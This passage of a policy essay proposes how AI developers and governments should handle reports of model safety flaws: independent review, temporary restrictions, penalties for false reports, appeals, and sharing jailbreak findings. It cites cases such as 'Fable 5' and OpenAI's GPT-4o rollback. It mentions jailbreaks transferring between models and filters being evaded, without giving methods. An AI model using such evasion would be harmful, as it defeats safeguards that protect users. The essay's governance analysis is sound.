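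An outside body with technical staff should settle such disagreements quickly. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, has already tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so a company might doubt its independence. A panel with experts from outside government would be easier to trust.

#### Restricting first and reviewing later

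For critical and high-severity reports, the developer should restrict the model before finishing its review, as OpenAI did that Sunday night. It should use the narrowest restriction that would work, and let it expire after, say, 72 hours unless a reviewer renews it. Otherwise a weak report could cut off millions of people for weeks. Someone also needs the authority to act at night or at a weekend. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority.

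A rival could exploit this step by exaggerating a flaw just before a competitor's launch. People will pay for false complaints, as the sale of the attack on Monitori's YouTube channel shows. Anyone who knowingly fabricates evidence should pay damages and lose priority for later reports, much as EU platforms must suspend people who keep sending unfounded notices. But penalties could scare off honest researchers, so they should never apply to someone who describes a real result but overestimates its importance.

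Three groups need a way to appeal: users who lose access, developers who receive an order, and people whose reports the developer rejects. Fable 5 provides examples of the first two. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic quietly downgraded some requests at the model's release and agreed to tell users only after criticism. Three days after the release, Anthropic received an order that didn't explain what was wrong. An order to withdraw a model should have to identify the flaw, just as a copyright notice has to identify the material it targets. Detailed explanations could teach an attacker how to get past a filter, so a user might learn only the general reason while an independent reviewer sees everything. The restriction should stay in place during an appeal if the risk is critical.

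#### Telling other developers and the public

A jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a tester has to fill in a form for each company. FLARE-AI can send one report to many developers and security agencies, though its creators haven't yet measured whether this speeds up fixes. The Content Incident Protocol shows that competitors can share urgent information after an attack.

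Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak would do the most harm to companies that haven't fixed the flaw. Developers could therefore send the working details only to companies whose models appear vulnerable, and give everyone else a general warning.

The public should eventually get a record of each serious case that gives the dates of the report and the repair, the severity rating and the restriction. OpenAI published most of this for GPT-4o within a week of the rollback. In the Fable 5 case, a dated record could have shown when Anthropic first heard about the flaw and what it offered to do, which is the main point in dispute between the company and Sacks. Developers will object that publication helps attackers and embarrasses companies that report honestly. To limit the help to attackers, the record can leave out the method, or include it only after every affected company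 has fixed its model. The embarrassment is harder to avoid, but it would be worse for a company if a tester published the dates first.
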